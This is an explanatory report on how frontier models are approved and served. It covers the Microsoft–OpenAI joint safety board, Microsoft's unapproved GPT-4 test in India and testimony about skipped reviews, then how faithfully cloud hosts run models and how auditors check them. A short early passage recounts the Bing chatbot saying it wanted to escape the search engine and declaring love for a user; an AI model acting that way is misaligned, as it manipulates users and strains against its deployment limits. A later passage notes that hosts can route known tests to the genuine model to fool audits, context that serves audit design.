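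Shaw's mention of a predecessor is also odd, because Microsoft had dated the joint board's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models it had reviewed. The companies may have reorganised or renamed the board after the launch. Microsoft did write in 2023 that it was still refining the process.

The failures began soon after the preview opened. Fortune (2023) reported that in a conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine and declared its love for him. On 15 February Microsoft admitted that it hadn't "fully" envisioned people using Bing for "social entertainment", according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Microsoft also limited the number of exchanges in a session, because long conversations could drift.

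Microsoft's tests of the application are probably mostly to blame. Microsoft wrote the chatbot's standing instructions, connected it to search results and decided how long a conversation could run. Its testers had tried ordinary use, but either they held too few long, personal conversations or Microsoft didn't treat the results as a reason to delay the release. The staged release limited the harm, since most people couldn't yet use the chatbot. However, Microsoft had already received complaints from a test in India about similar behaviour.

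### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Fortune found that a user in India had complained publicly about the chatbot on 23 November 2022, more than two months before the Bing Chat preview. Microsoft did not specify in that statement which models it had added to the tests by then, and the complaint alone is not enough to determine whether that user's chatbot ran on GPT-4.

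The board's role became public on 4 June 2024, when the New York Times published the concerns of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. The Times reported that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the model more widely.

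Shaw denied this, telling the newspaper that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023. At the time, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft disputed the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the newspaper's article.

Microsoft then reversed its position, and sources disagree about when. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places the confirmation after a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. That can't be the first confirmation, because Warren and Trahan had already described Microsoft's denial and reversal in their letter of 8 August 2024, which referred to Microsoft's "admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval.

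The letter cites the New York Times article for the reversal, but the NZ Herald's copy of that article contains only the denial, so the Times probably updated its article after other newspapers had republished it. Microsoft changed its account between early June and early August 2024, and may merely have confirmed the new account again in 2026.

According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker's investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead without clearance, and nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. Tasha McCauley, then a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

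These details are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI advised against the test, someone there knew that Microsoft was considering it. The people who gave the advice may not have learned that Microsoft had gone ahead, or may not have told the directors. Either way, someone should have told both companies' leaders immediately that the approval was missing, and McCauley should not have had to learn of it in an informal conversation.

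Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the model in the Indian test posed little risk itself, but that the precedent mattered. Her assessment is sensible. GPT-4 was far less capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the reported harm was a rude or erratic chatbot. But an engineer who can skip the review of a fairly harmless model can skip it for a dangerous one in the same way, and only a review can reliably show whether a model is dangerous.

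In their published replies, the companies don't address Campbell's point about precedent. Shaw's reply, which Microsoft later withdrew, was about which model Microsoft had used. At the trial, according to a court report in the Piedmont Exedra, Campbell agreed under cross-examination that OpenAI needed computing power, which Microsoft supplied, for commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

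### GPT-4 features without approval

Microsoft committed the breach in the Indian test, but Helen Toner, another former OpenAI director, described a problem on OpenAI's side from about the same time. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 reporting in the Wall Street Journal, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 that some considered controversial. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

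Altman may have made an honest mistake, for example by treating a review in progress as complete. But the directors depended on management for such information and came to doubt it. McCauley testified in 2026 that they "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She and Toner were among the directors who voted to fire Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and both women left the board. The jury heard from both about the decision (Fortune, 2026).

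Toner's experience also counts slightly in the safety board's favour. The safety board had reviewed the three additions separately, or at least recorded separate decisions, so a director who asked for the evidence could discover the error. In the Indian case, the directors had no reason to ask because they didn't know Microsoft had begun a test.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In video testimony shown to the jury on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made a similar accusation against Altman about a later model. She said under oath that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré (2026) reported for Futurism.

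Murati had checked Altman's statement with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks (2026). She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". Her testimony is stronger evidence than a general impression of dishonesty, because she checked the claim with the person most likely to know. Kwon and Altman could still have misunderstood each other.

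Musk's lawyer Steven Molo identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI introduced in November 2023. He contended that Altman had released it without a safety review after falsely telling others that it needed none. Murati's reported words show a disagreement about whether the model had to go to the board, but they don't establish that OpenAI released it without a review.

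Molo put his version of events to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo would prove the facts, so his answer is not evidence that they happened. In reply, Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, attacked Schizer's lack of expertise in AI and stressed the value of the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI. The court report includes no response from Jackson on the skipped review.

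Altman's reported reply was also general. He testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Miller (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex that several other witnesses denied that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. OpenAI argued that Musk, who owns a competing AI company, had sued mainly to weaken a rival.

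Musk's motives don't make Murati's testimony less credible. She wasn't a party to the case, and she criticised Musk as well. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that she remembered Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. But she left OpenAI and now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has an interest of her own.

The jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, so OpenAI won without a finding on whether Altman had misled Murati or whether GPT-4 Turbo had missed a review. The jury also made no finding on the Indian test, though Microsoft's own admission about it is better evidence than most of the testimony.

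### Whether the board still operates

OpenAI's latest public statement about the board appears to be its letter to senators of 31 July 2024. Later documents don't clarify the board's status. OpenAI's frameworks assign release decisions to internal groups, and Microsoft's framework mainly concerns its own models. The board could still exist under a private agreement between the two companies, which their own frameworks wouldn't necessarily cover.

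OpenAI publishes safety information on its Deployment Safety Hub, to which Amazon refers its customers. Despite the similar name, the hub's existence is not evidence that the joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed GPT-6 Astra.

Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. In October 2025, OpenAI completed its conversion to a for-profit structure and renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft. The companies announced that Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), with "appropriate safety guardrails". They also agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Parts of the contract depend on the panel's verdict, but the panel doesn't decide whether a particular model is safe to release, so it can't replace the joint board.

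The October 2025 terms required OpenAI's services for software developers to remain exclusive to Microsoft's cloud. That exclusivity had ended by September 2026, when Amazon began selling GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock.

Sales through other clouds make the board's authority harder to define. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the board approved decisions "by either party" to deploy a powerful model. Read literally, that wording would cover OpenAI's decision to supply such a model to Amazon. Microsoft would then have a vote on what its largest cloud competitor could sell, and a commercial reason to find safety problems. Amazon would have to accept the decision of a board on which it had no seat.

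The companies could avoid this conflict by having the board review only the model, or only what Microsoft sells. In the first case, Amazon would benefit from the review without taking part. In the second, a bank could rent a model that the board had approved from Microsoft, or rent the same model from Amazon without that approval. The companies haven't disclosed which arrangement they use, if the board still meets.

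The public evidence also doesn't show whether Amazon, Google or Anthropic has a similar arrangement with another company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks from AI, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It compares what each company promises to do about its own models, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal a joint review that two of them ran under a private contract.

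### What a joint board can add

A joint board is most useful when each company has evidence that the other lacks. Before the Bing Chat preview, OpenAI reportedly knew about inconsistencies in GPT-4, and Microsoft had a complaint from India about its chatbot. A board that saw both would have had good reason to ask for more tests of long conversations. The companies could have exchanged this evidence without a board, but then either could have gone ahead without the other's agreement.

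The board can also restrain whichever company is in more of a hurry. That was Microsoft in India and, by Murati's account, OpenAI's chief executive in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. A review that needs both companies' consent could have stopped either of them, as long as someone brought the model to the board.

But Microsoft's vote was no more independent than its tests, because the company owned a share of OpenAI, supplied its computers and wanted GPT-4 for its own search engine. Kokotajlo argued that AI needs a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" instead of private companies that race each other in secret. Microsoft also supported outside control, calling in 2023 for a licensing system that would give regulators information about companies' evaluations. A joint board could supply evidence to such a regulator but couldn't replace it.

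Part of the original case for the board has also weakened, because OpenAI, which had no published framework for extreme risks in 2021, now has one with its own reviewers. Another committee reading the same results might add little except delay. Joint approval is also hard to reconcile with the Coalition for Secure AI's rule of one accountable party, since each company can blame the other's vote. A board would add more if it focused on questions neither company can answer alone, such as whether Microsoft's filters cover the weaknesses OpenAI found in the model.

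A board like this needs a clear rule for when a review is required. Engineers may not consider a test on a small share of search users a release, and an updated model may seem too similar to the previous one to need another review. Microsoft's 2023 description refers to downstream deployment, so it seems to cover the Indian test. It is less clear about a new version of a model that the board has already approved, which may be why Altman and Murati could disagree about GPT-4 Turbo and Murati had to ask a lawyer whether the rule applied. A better rule would require a review before anyone outside the two companies uses a new model or version, and would let only the board grant exceptions.

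The companies also need a way to enforce the board's refusals. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft was able to test GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. The companies could configure their release systems so that no version above the threshold receives public requests until the board approves it. The Bing engineers would then have discovered before the test began that they lacked approval. By Kokotajlo's account, the board learned of the test from reports that something was wrong.

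The safety board's decisions need a written record that OpenAI's directors and Microsoft's leaders can see without asking the person who wants to launch. Toner found the error about the GPT-4 features because she asked for proof. If the safety board had sent its decisions directly to the directors, they would already have known that two of the three features lacked approval. A notice of any launch without approval would matter even more, because a skipped review leaves no decision to record.

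Customers would need much less detail. For each model, the companies could publish the version reviewed, the date, the outcome and any conditions, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. A bank choosing between Foundry and Bedrock could then see whether Microsoft had taken part in approving Astra and whether the approval applied to both services. Such a list would also make a missing review harder to deny. When Shaw said in June 2024 that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model, outsiders had no public record to check his claim against.

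## Checking that the hosted copy behaves like the tested model

Even if the bank knew which version of GPT-6 Astra OpenAI had tested and approved, it would still need to know whether Microsoft or Amazon runs that version correctly. *Serving fidelity* is how closely a hosted copy of a model behaves like the version its developer tested. It can be poor even when the host has the right weights, because the model's answers also depend on a lot of other software.

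### How identical weights give different answers

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant about the fee for cash withdrawals abroad. The serving software uses a *prompt template* to arrange the question, the bank's instructions and the retrieved passages in the layout used in the model's training. It then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The chips calculate a probability for every possible next token, and sampling code picks one at random according to those probabilities. These two steps repeat until the reply is complete. A parser then separates the answer from the model's reasoning and any requests to use a tool, such as a search.

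Two hosts can differ at every step of running the same model. A host can store each weight as a 16-bit number or round it to eight or four bits to save memory and money. This rounding, called *quantization*, slightly shifts the model's probabilities for the next token, and one different token early in a reply can change everything after it. Different chips, and the compilers that translate a model's code for them, can also round the same calculation differently.

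A host's settings affect a model's output as much as its arithmetic does. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and top-p excludes the least likely tokens. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it traced many complaints about poor benchmark scores to wrong values for such settings. A host may also accept less text than the model can handle, cut replies short, or ignore a customer's request for more reasoning. It can change any of this without telling customers.

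Faults in the prompt template can do the most damage. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. In a test of 4,000 requests, the model made about 1,300 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 on vLLM. This was mainly because vLLM dropped a setting that marks the start of the model's turn, so the model continued the user's text instead of replying to it. vLLM also turned empty messages in the conversation history into stray code in the prompt, and its parser discarded usable tool calls because their identifiers were in a slightly wrong format. After the engineer and Moonshot fixed the template, the same weights produced about 1,000 valid calls.

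Such faults are honest mistakes, but a host can also serve a worse model on purpose to cut costs. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) distinguishes ordinary software differences from three other practices: undisclosed quantization, running a much worse copy on a few servers in a pool, and selling another model under the requested name. All of these can look the same to the bank, which sees only worse answers.

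### Anthropic's three serving faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes in unusual detail three serving faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. At the time, Anthropic offered Claude through its own service as well as Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and ran it on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google.

From 5 August, one fault sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type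 of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so the fault affected some users far more than the average user.

Another fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips. The setting occasionally made very unsuitable tokens likely, so an answer to an English question could include a Thai word, and code could contain obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

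The compiler fault was the hardest to trace. Claude calculated token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's chips converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Parts of the system then identified different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because it thought the rewrite had fixed the cause. That exposed a second problem, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

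The nonsense tokens and the compiler fault affected only Anthropic's own service, and Anthropic did not report what share of requests either one affected. A bank using Claude on Bedrock would therefore have had fewer bad answers that month than a bank buying directly from Anthropic. But Bedrock's customers waited longer for the routing repair. Anthropic had completed it on its own service and Vertex AI by 16 September, but it was still being rolled out on Bedrock when Anthropic published its account.

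Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked samples by hand and tried changes on small groups first. The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and because the results varied too much from run to run. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

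A benchmark can easily miss such a fault. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and a fault ruins 1% of its replies. The score drops to about 94%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would have to ask the working copy about 9,000 separate questions and the faulty copy another 9,000, far more than most benchmarks contain.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working copies from broken ones, and added a test for unexpected characters. It replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and continuous quality evaluations on the systems that serve customers. The continuous evaluations are probably the most important change, because a test on a separate server can't detect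 customer requests being sent to the wrong server.

### OpenAI's open model on different clouds

Outsiders can't run their own copy of Claude, but they can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and compare hosted copies with their own. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave each host's copy the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination 32 times, with reasoning effort set to high. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Six hosts scored 93.3%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80%. The lowest score, 36.7%, came from CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models.

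Lucas Pickup of Microsoft confirmed that Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score had risen to 93.3% by 20 August. Amazon Bedrock's score had slipped to 80%, and Willison found no explanation for its results. The exam has only 30 problems, so a change of 3.3 points is a single problem and may be chance. But Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* also put Bedrock 6.3 points behind the leading host on a set of hard science questions and 4.9 points behind on following instructions.

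OpenAI added a compatibility test to the model's public code so that hosts could check details such as tool calls. Artificial Analysis (2026) later launched a regular comparison, the Endpoint Accuracy Index, in August. An endpoint is the address at which a customer's software reaches a particular hosted model. The company runs the official weights on its own machines with the developer's recommended settings, then reports each host's score as a percentage of the score from that run.

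Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three equally weighted tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 difficult academic questions and 25 questions about very long documents. The company repeats the long-document questions 25 times and publishes a margin of error with every score. At the launch, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. Some also produced far less reasoning at the same setting. For GLM-5.2, another open model, the strictest limits on reply length cut scores on the academic questions to half the reference score or less.

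The scores for gpt-oss-120b in late November 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*:

| Host | AIME score, mid-August 2025 | AIME score, 20 August 2025 | Share of reference score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
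| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Google Vertex AI | not listed | 83.3% | 78% |

Ten of the 15 hosts reached at least 97% of the reference, and Google was the lowest. Small differences in either direction can be chance, so Bedrock's 104% doesn't mean that Amazon improved the model. The AIME tests mathematics, while the newer index also tests tools and long documents, so Together AI's service hasn't necessarily become worse since 2025. The newer figures are more useful for the bank's assistant, which depends on both tools and long documents.

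### Moonshot's checks of companies that serve Kimi

Moonshot AI began checking hosts after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. One score, F1, measures whether the hosted copy calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's service. It combines the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The other score is the share of tool calls that have a valid format.

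The model's choices are partly random, so even two runs on Moonshot's own service don't match perfectly. When Moonshot repeated the test on its service with the September 2025 version of K2, the F1 score averaged 84%, so Moonshot accepted any score above 80% from a host. In the results of 15 November 2025, Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%. Nebius's copy called a tool 644 times, compared with 1,274 for Moonshot's. All of Groq's calls had a valid format, but its copy too often called tools on different requests than Moonshot's did.

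By contrast, several hosts' copies called tools at the right times but often made invalid calls. Only about 72% of Together AI's and Baseten's calls were valid. The standard open-source programs did little better in the same test, with 76% for vLLM and 73% for SGLang, so the hosts may have been running ordinary software unmodified, without secretly compressing the model. According to vLLM, Moonshot's own service scored 100% partly because it has an extra component that stops the model from calling tools the customer hasn't offered. vLLM lacked such a component at the time.

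Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it gains when they look bad. But it has published the test program and half the test data, so a host can check its own result. A bigger weakness is that Moonshot reached many of the hosts through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to them, and this forwarding could have caused some of the differences.

In 2026 Moonshot released a broader verifier with Kimi K2.6. The verifier first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then tests images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. It has promised a public ranking.

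Scores for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, vary much less between hosts than those for gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* puts 11 endpoints at between 95% and 101% of the reference score, with Amazon Bedrock at 99%. Early access may have helped, although the two models also have different hosts. In *Moonshot vs Fireworks for Kimi K3 frontend agents*, Jess Wang (2026) compared two of the 11 by having the model rebuild 20 web pages three times on each. On a visual similarity scale from 0 to 1, the hosts differed by 0.004, with a margin of error from 0.058 in one host's favour to 0.054 in the other's. Wang, who works for a company that sells evaluation software, warned that this doesn't prove the hosts are equal, and that they may run different weights or a different precision under the same model name.

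Neither Moonshot's verifier nor the Endpoint Accuracy Index measures how often a hosted copy refuses harmful requests. A hosted copy could do well on both and still refuse such requests less often than the developer's system card reports.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

A benchmark can also miss differences that don't change the score, such as when two copies both get 80% but fail on different questions. A statistical test can instead compare all the text two endpoints produce and estimate whether it comes from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*, using a measure called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD).

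The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted reference copy and to the host. If the two copies behave the same, an answer from the host should resemble an answer from the reference about as much as two reference answers resemble each other. In words, the MMD is the average similarity of two reference answers, plus the average similarity of two host answers, minus twice the average similarity of one answer from each. In symbols:

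MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here P is the reference copy, and x and x′ are two of its answers. Q is the host's copy, and y and y′ are two of its answers. The function k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, and E stands for the average. The result is zero if both copies give every answer equally often. (Some papers use the square root of this quantity.)

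Suppose the only possible answers to a question are yes and no. The reference copy outputs yes 90% of the time, and the host's copy does so 60% of the time. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two host answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One answer from each matches with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

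The MMD estimated from real samples is rarely exactly zero, even for identical copies. The tester therefore pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD. If the original value is larger than nearly all the values from the random splits, the two copies probably differ.

Long answers almost never match word for word, so Gao and colleagues used a less strict measure of similarity, the number of positions where two answers have the same token. They tried it on copies they had deliberately quantized or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies text as AI-written). With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test's median *power*, its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit copies.

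The researchers then tested four of Meta's Llama models at 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity failed every test, and one of its copies was about as far from the official weights as a different model would be. Amazon Bedrock failed five of eight tests, while Azure passed all eight. Together AI also passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, had co-founded Together AI, but the team didn't share the work with any host before publication.

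A failed test shows a difference but not necessarily a worse model. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the MMD and the difference in accuracy on programming tasks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that, with smaller models, the test had less than a 20% chance of detecting quantization, and usually close to 5%, which is little better than guessing. It also found that the distance between honest copies could be large because hosts used different serving software. The paper treats such results as false alarms, which they are if the question is whether the host cheated, but the bank would still want to know that its assistant behaves differently.

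Later methods need less output or different access. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer from the host and about 100 from a local copy, then checks how the host's tokens rank among the local copy's probabilities. The test requires the model's weights, so the bank couldn't use it on Astra. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) needs only the developer's service as a reference and a few hundred tokens of output. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools a model calls, which suits an assistant that can act on a customer's account.

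An auditor who uses the developer's service as the reference assumes that it works correctly. In August 2025, Anthropic's own service had more faults than Bedrock or Vertex AI. An auditor who compared Claude on Bedrock with Claude on Anthropic's service that month might have found a difference and wrongly blamed Amazon.

*Token Arena* (2026) labels endpoints for customers by how closely they match the developer's service. It sends 1,024 fixed prompts to each endpoint and compares the endpoint's token probabilities with those of the developer's service to produce a similarity score out of 100. An endpoint that scores at least 99.5 counts as faithful, one between 95 and 99.5 as drifted, and anything lower as quantized or modified. The benchmark doesn't penalise a host that openly sells a compressed version under a different name, which is sensible because a customer may prefer a cheaper copy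 but needs to know that it is compressed.

A dishonest host could recognise a known test and send those requests to the genuine model. *Ventor-QTest* cites work in which a model trained to imitate another's test answers fooled this kind of check. *One Token Is Enough* makes tests harder to recognise by generating new everyday questions for each audit. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits a random sample of real requests by rerunning them at full precision inside a protected part of the processor. This gives much stronger evidence but requires the host's cooperation. Full mathematical proofs of correct computation are even harder to use. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove that a model far smaller than any current chatbot had computed a single prediction correctly.

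### How many requests it takes to find a rare fault

If a fault affects 1% of requests, the chance that n random requests all miss it is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 requests. The bank would therefore need about 300 random requests for a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once.

Encountering a fault isn't the same as recognising it. A Thai word in an English answer is obvious, but a slightly worse explanation of a fee looks like an ordinary mistake. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula that allows for this:

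n = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here δ is the accepted chance of missing the fault, ε is the share of requests it affects, and q is the chance that the tester recognises an affected reply. If δ is 5%, ε is 1% and the tester recognises every affected reply, n is about 300. If the tester recognises only one in five, n rises to about 1,500.

Even if the bank recognized every faulty response, it would have needed about 1,700 requests at the 0.18% peak on Bedrock in 2025, and about 750,000 at the share Anthropic reported for Vertex AI. Testing can't rule out faults as rare as the one on Vertex AI, but they affect very few customers.

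The formula assumes that requests are independent, but Anthropic's weren't. If follow-up messages keep going to the same server, 300 messages in one conversation may test only one machine. The bank should start new conversations and spread them across several days, times of day and, where possible, regions.

### How long an audit remains valid

An audit describes an endpoint on the day of the test, and the host can change the endpoint the next day. To measure how often this happens, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months, using the token probabilities that some services return with their answers. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. When the researchers asked about some of them, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from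 the hosts, some of the 37 could be false alarms.

At Fireworks, the study found nine suspected changes in 4.1 years of combined observation, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, only about one endpoint in nine would go a year without one. The estimate comes from one host and a few months of data, but it suggests that the results of a yearly audit would often be out of date before the next audit.

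*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how such changes affect an earlier result. In September 2025, four models decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth had the same name but behaved differently. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four fifths as strongly as before. The companies promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less than promised.

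Facchini distinguishes *version drift*, where the same model runs with different software, filters or settings, from *product drift*, where the name now refers to another model or to none. The replies don't reveal either. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, and Facchini argues that a change in the model should trigger a new audit instead. That would work only if the host announces changes, so Facchini also wants every reply to carry a record of the exact version that produced it. The record would have to include the serving software and settings as well as the weights, because a record of the weights alone wouldn't have revealed Azure's reasoning fault.

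Continuous monitoring can catch changes that nobody announces. By the figures in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $146 with Gao and colleagues' test, but 14 cents by tracking the probability of a single token. Many services don't reveal those probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the text of replies. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter the answer. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same ordinary prompts for every endpoint and adds up the evidence over time, so a tester can check the results at any point without raising the risk of a false alarm. These methods are good at detecting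 changes, but someone then has to find out whether the answers got worse.

### Who should repeat the tests

The host or other company that runs the serving software should test before and after each change, because it knows when changes happen and can reverse them. It also needs to test the system that customers use, with its routing and filters in place.

The developer should supply the tests and the expected scores. OpenAI and Moonshot have done this for their open models, and they could do it privately for models whose weights are secret. A developer can also test a host's service as a paying customer, even where it can't see the host's logs, as on Bedrock. Independent testers add a check on both the developer and the host, but the Endpoint Accuracy Index covers mostly open models, and its results show only how a service performed when it was tested.

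The bank needs to do some testing itself because the other companies' tests don't contain its questions. It could save a few hundred typical prompts, along with the passages its search retrieved for them, and run them every week on both its host and the developer's own service. Saving the passages keeps later changes in the bank's documents or search from affecting the comparison. If only the host's answers become worse, the bank has evidence to take to the host, though whether it can demand a repair depends on the contract. If both become worse, the developer has probably changed the model. If customers complain but neither set of answers has become worse, the bank should check its own documents and search first.

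## Measuring whether the product's answers are accurate

If the bank asks its assistant the same questions every week, it will notice when the assistant changes. But the assistant can give the same wrong answer every week, even if the host serves the model perfectly. To measure how often the assistant is wrong, the bank needs a definition of a right answer, a way to judge hundreds of replies, and an estimate of how often the judge makes mistakes.

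### Truth, groundedness, relevance and similarity

In its 2023 account for the British government, Microsoft listed three measures of a model's answers: groundedness, which is how well the source text supports an answer; relevance, which is how directly it addresses the question; and similarity, which is how closely it matches a reference answer prepared in advance. None of these is the same as factual truth. For example, Microsoft scores even a correct claim as ungrounded if the source text doesn't support it.

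This rule is sensible for the bank because a model may have learned the right fee from a web page in its training data and could go on repeating it after the bank changes the fee. The rule also lets the judge check whether the passages support the answer without any other information about the bank's fees.

Suppose a customer asks about the bank's 2% charge for cash withdrawals abroad. Each of these replies has a different combination of the four properties:

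| Reply | Passage supplied to the model | True | Grounded | Relevant | Matches the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The charge is 2%." | Current fee schedule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The charge is 1.5%." | Old fee schedule | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The charge is 2%." | Page about lost cards | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You can report a lost card at any hour." | Page about lost cards | Yes | Yes | No | No |

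Similarity can catch the outdated fee only if the judge compares facts. "The charge is 1.5%" and "The charge is 2%" share nearly all their words, so a measure based on wording would rate them very similar. Reference answers also go out of date. If the bank's staff wrote theirs before the charge rose in March, the test would mark the correct reply wrong and the outdated one right.

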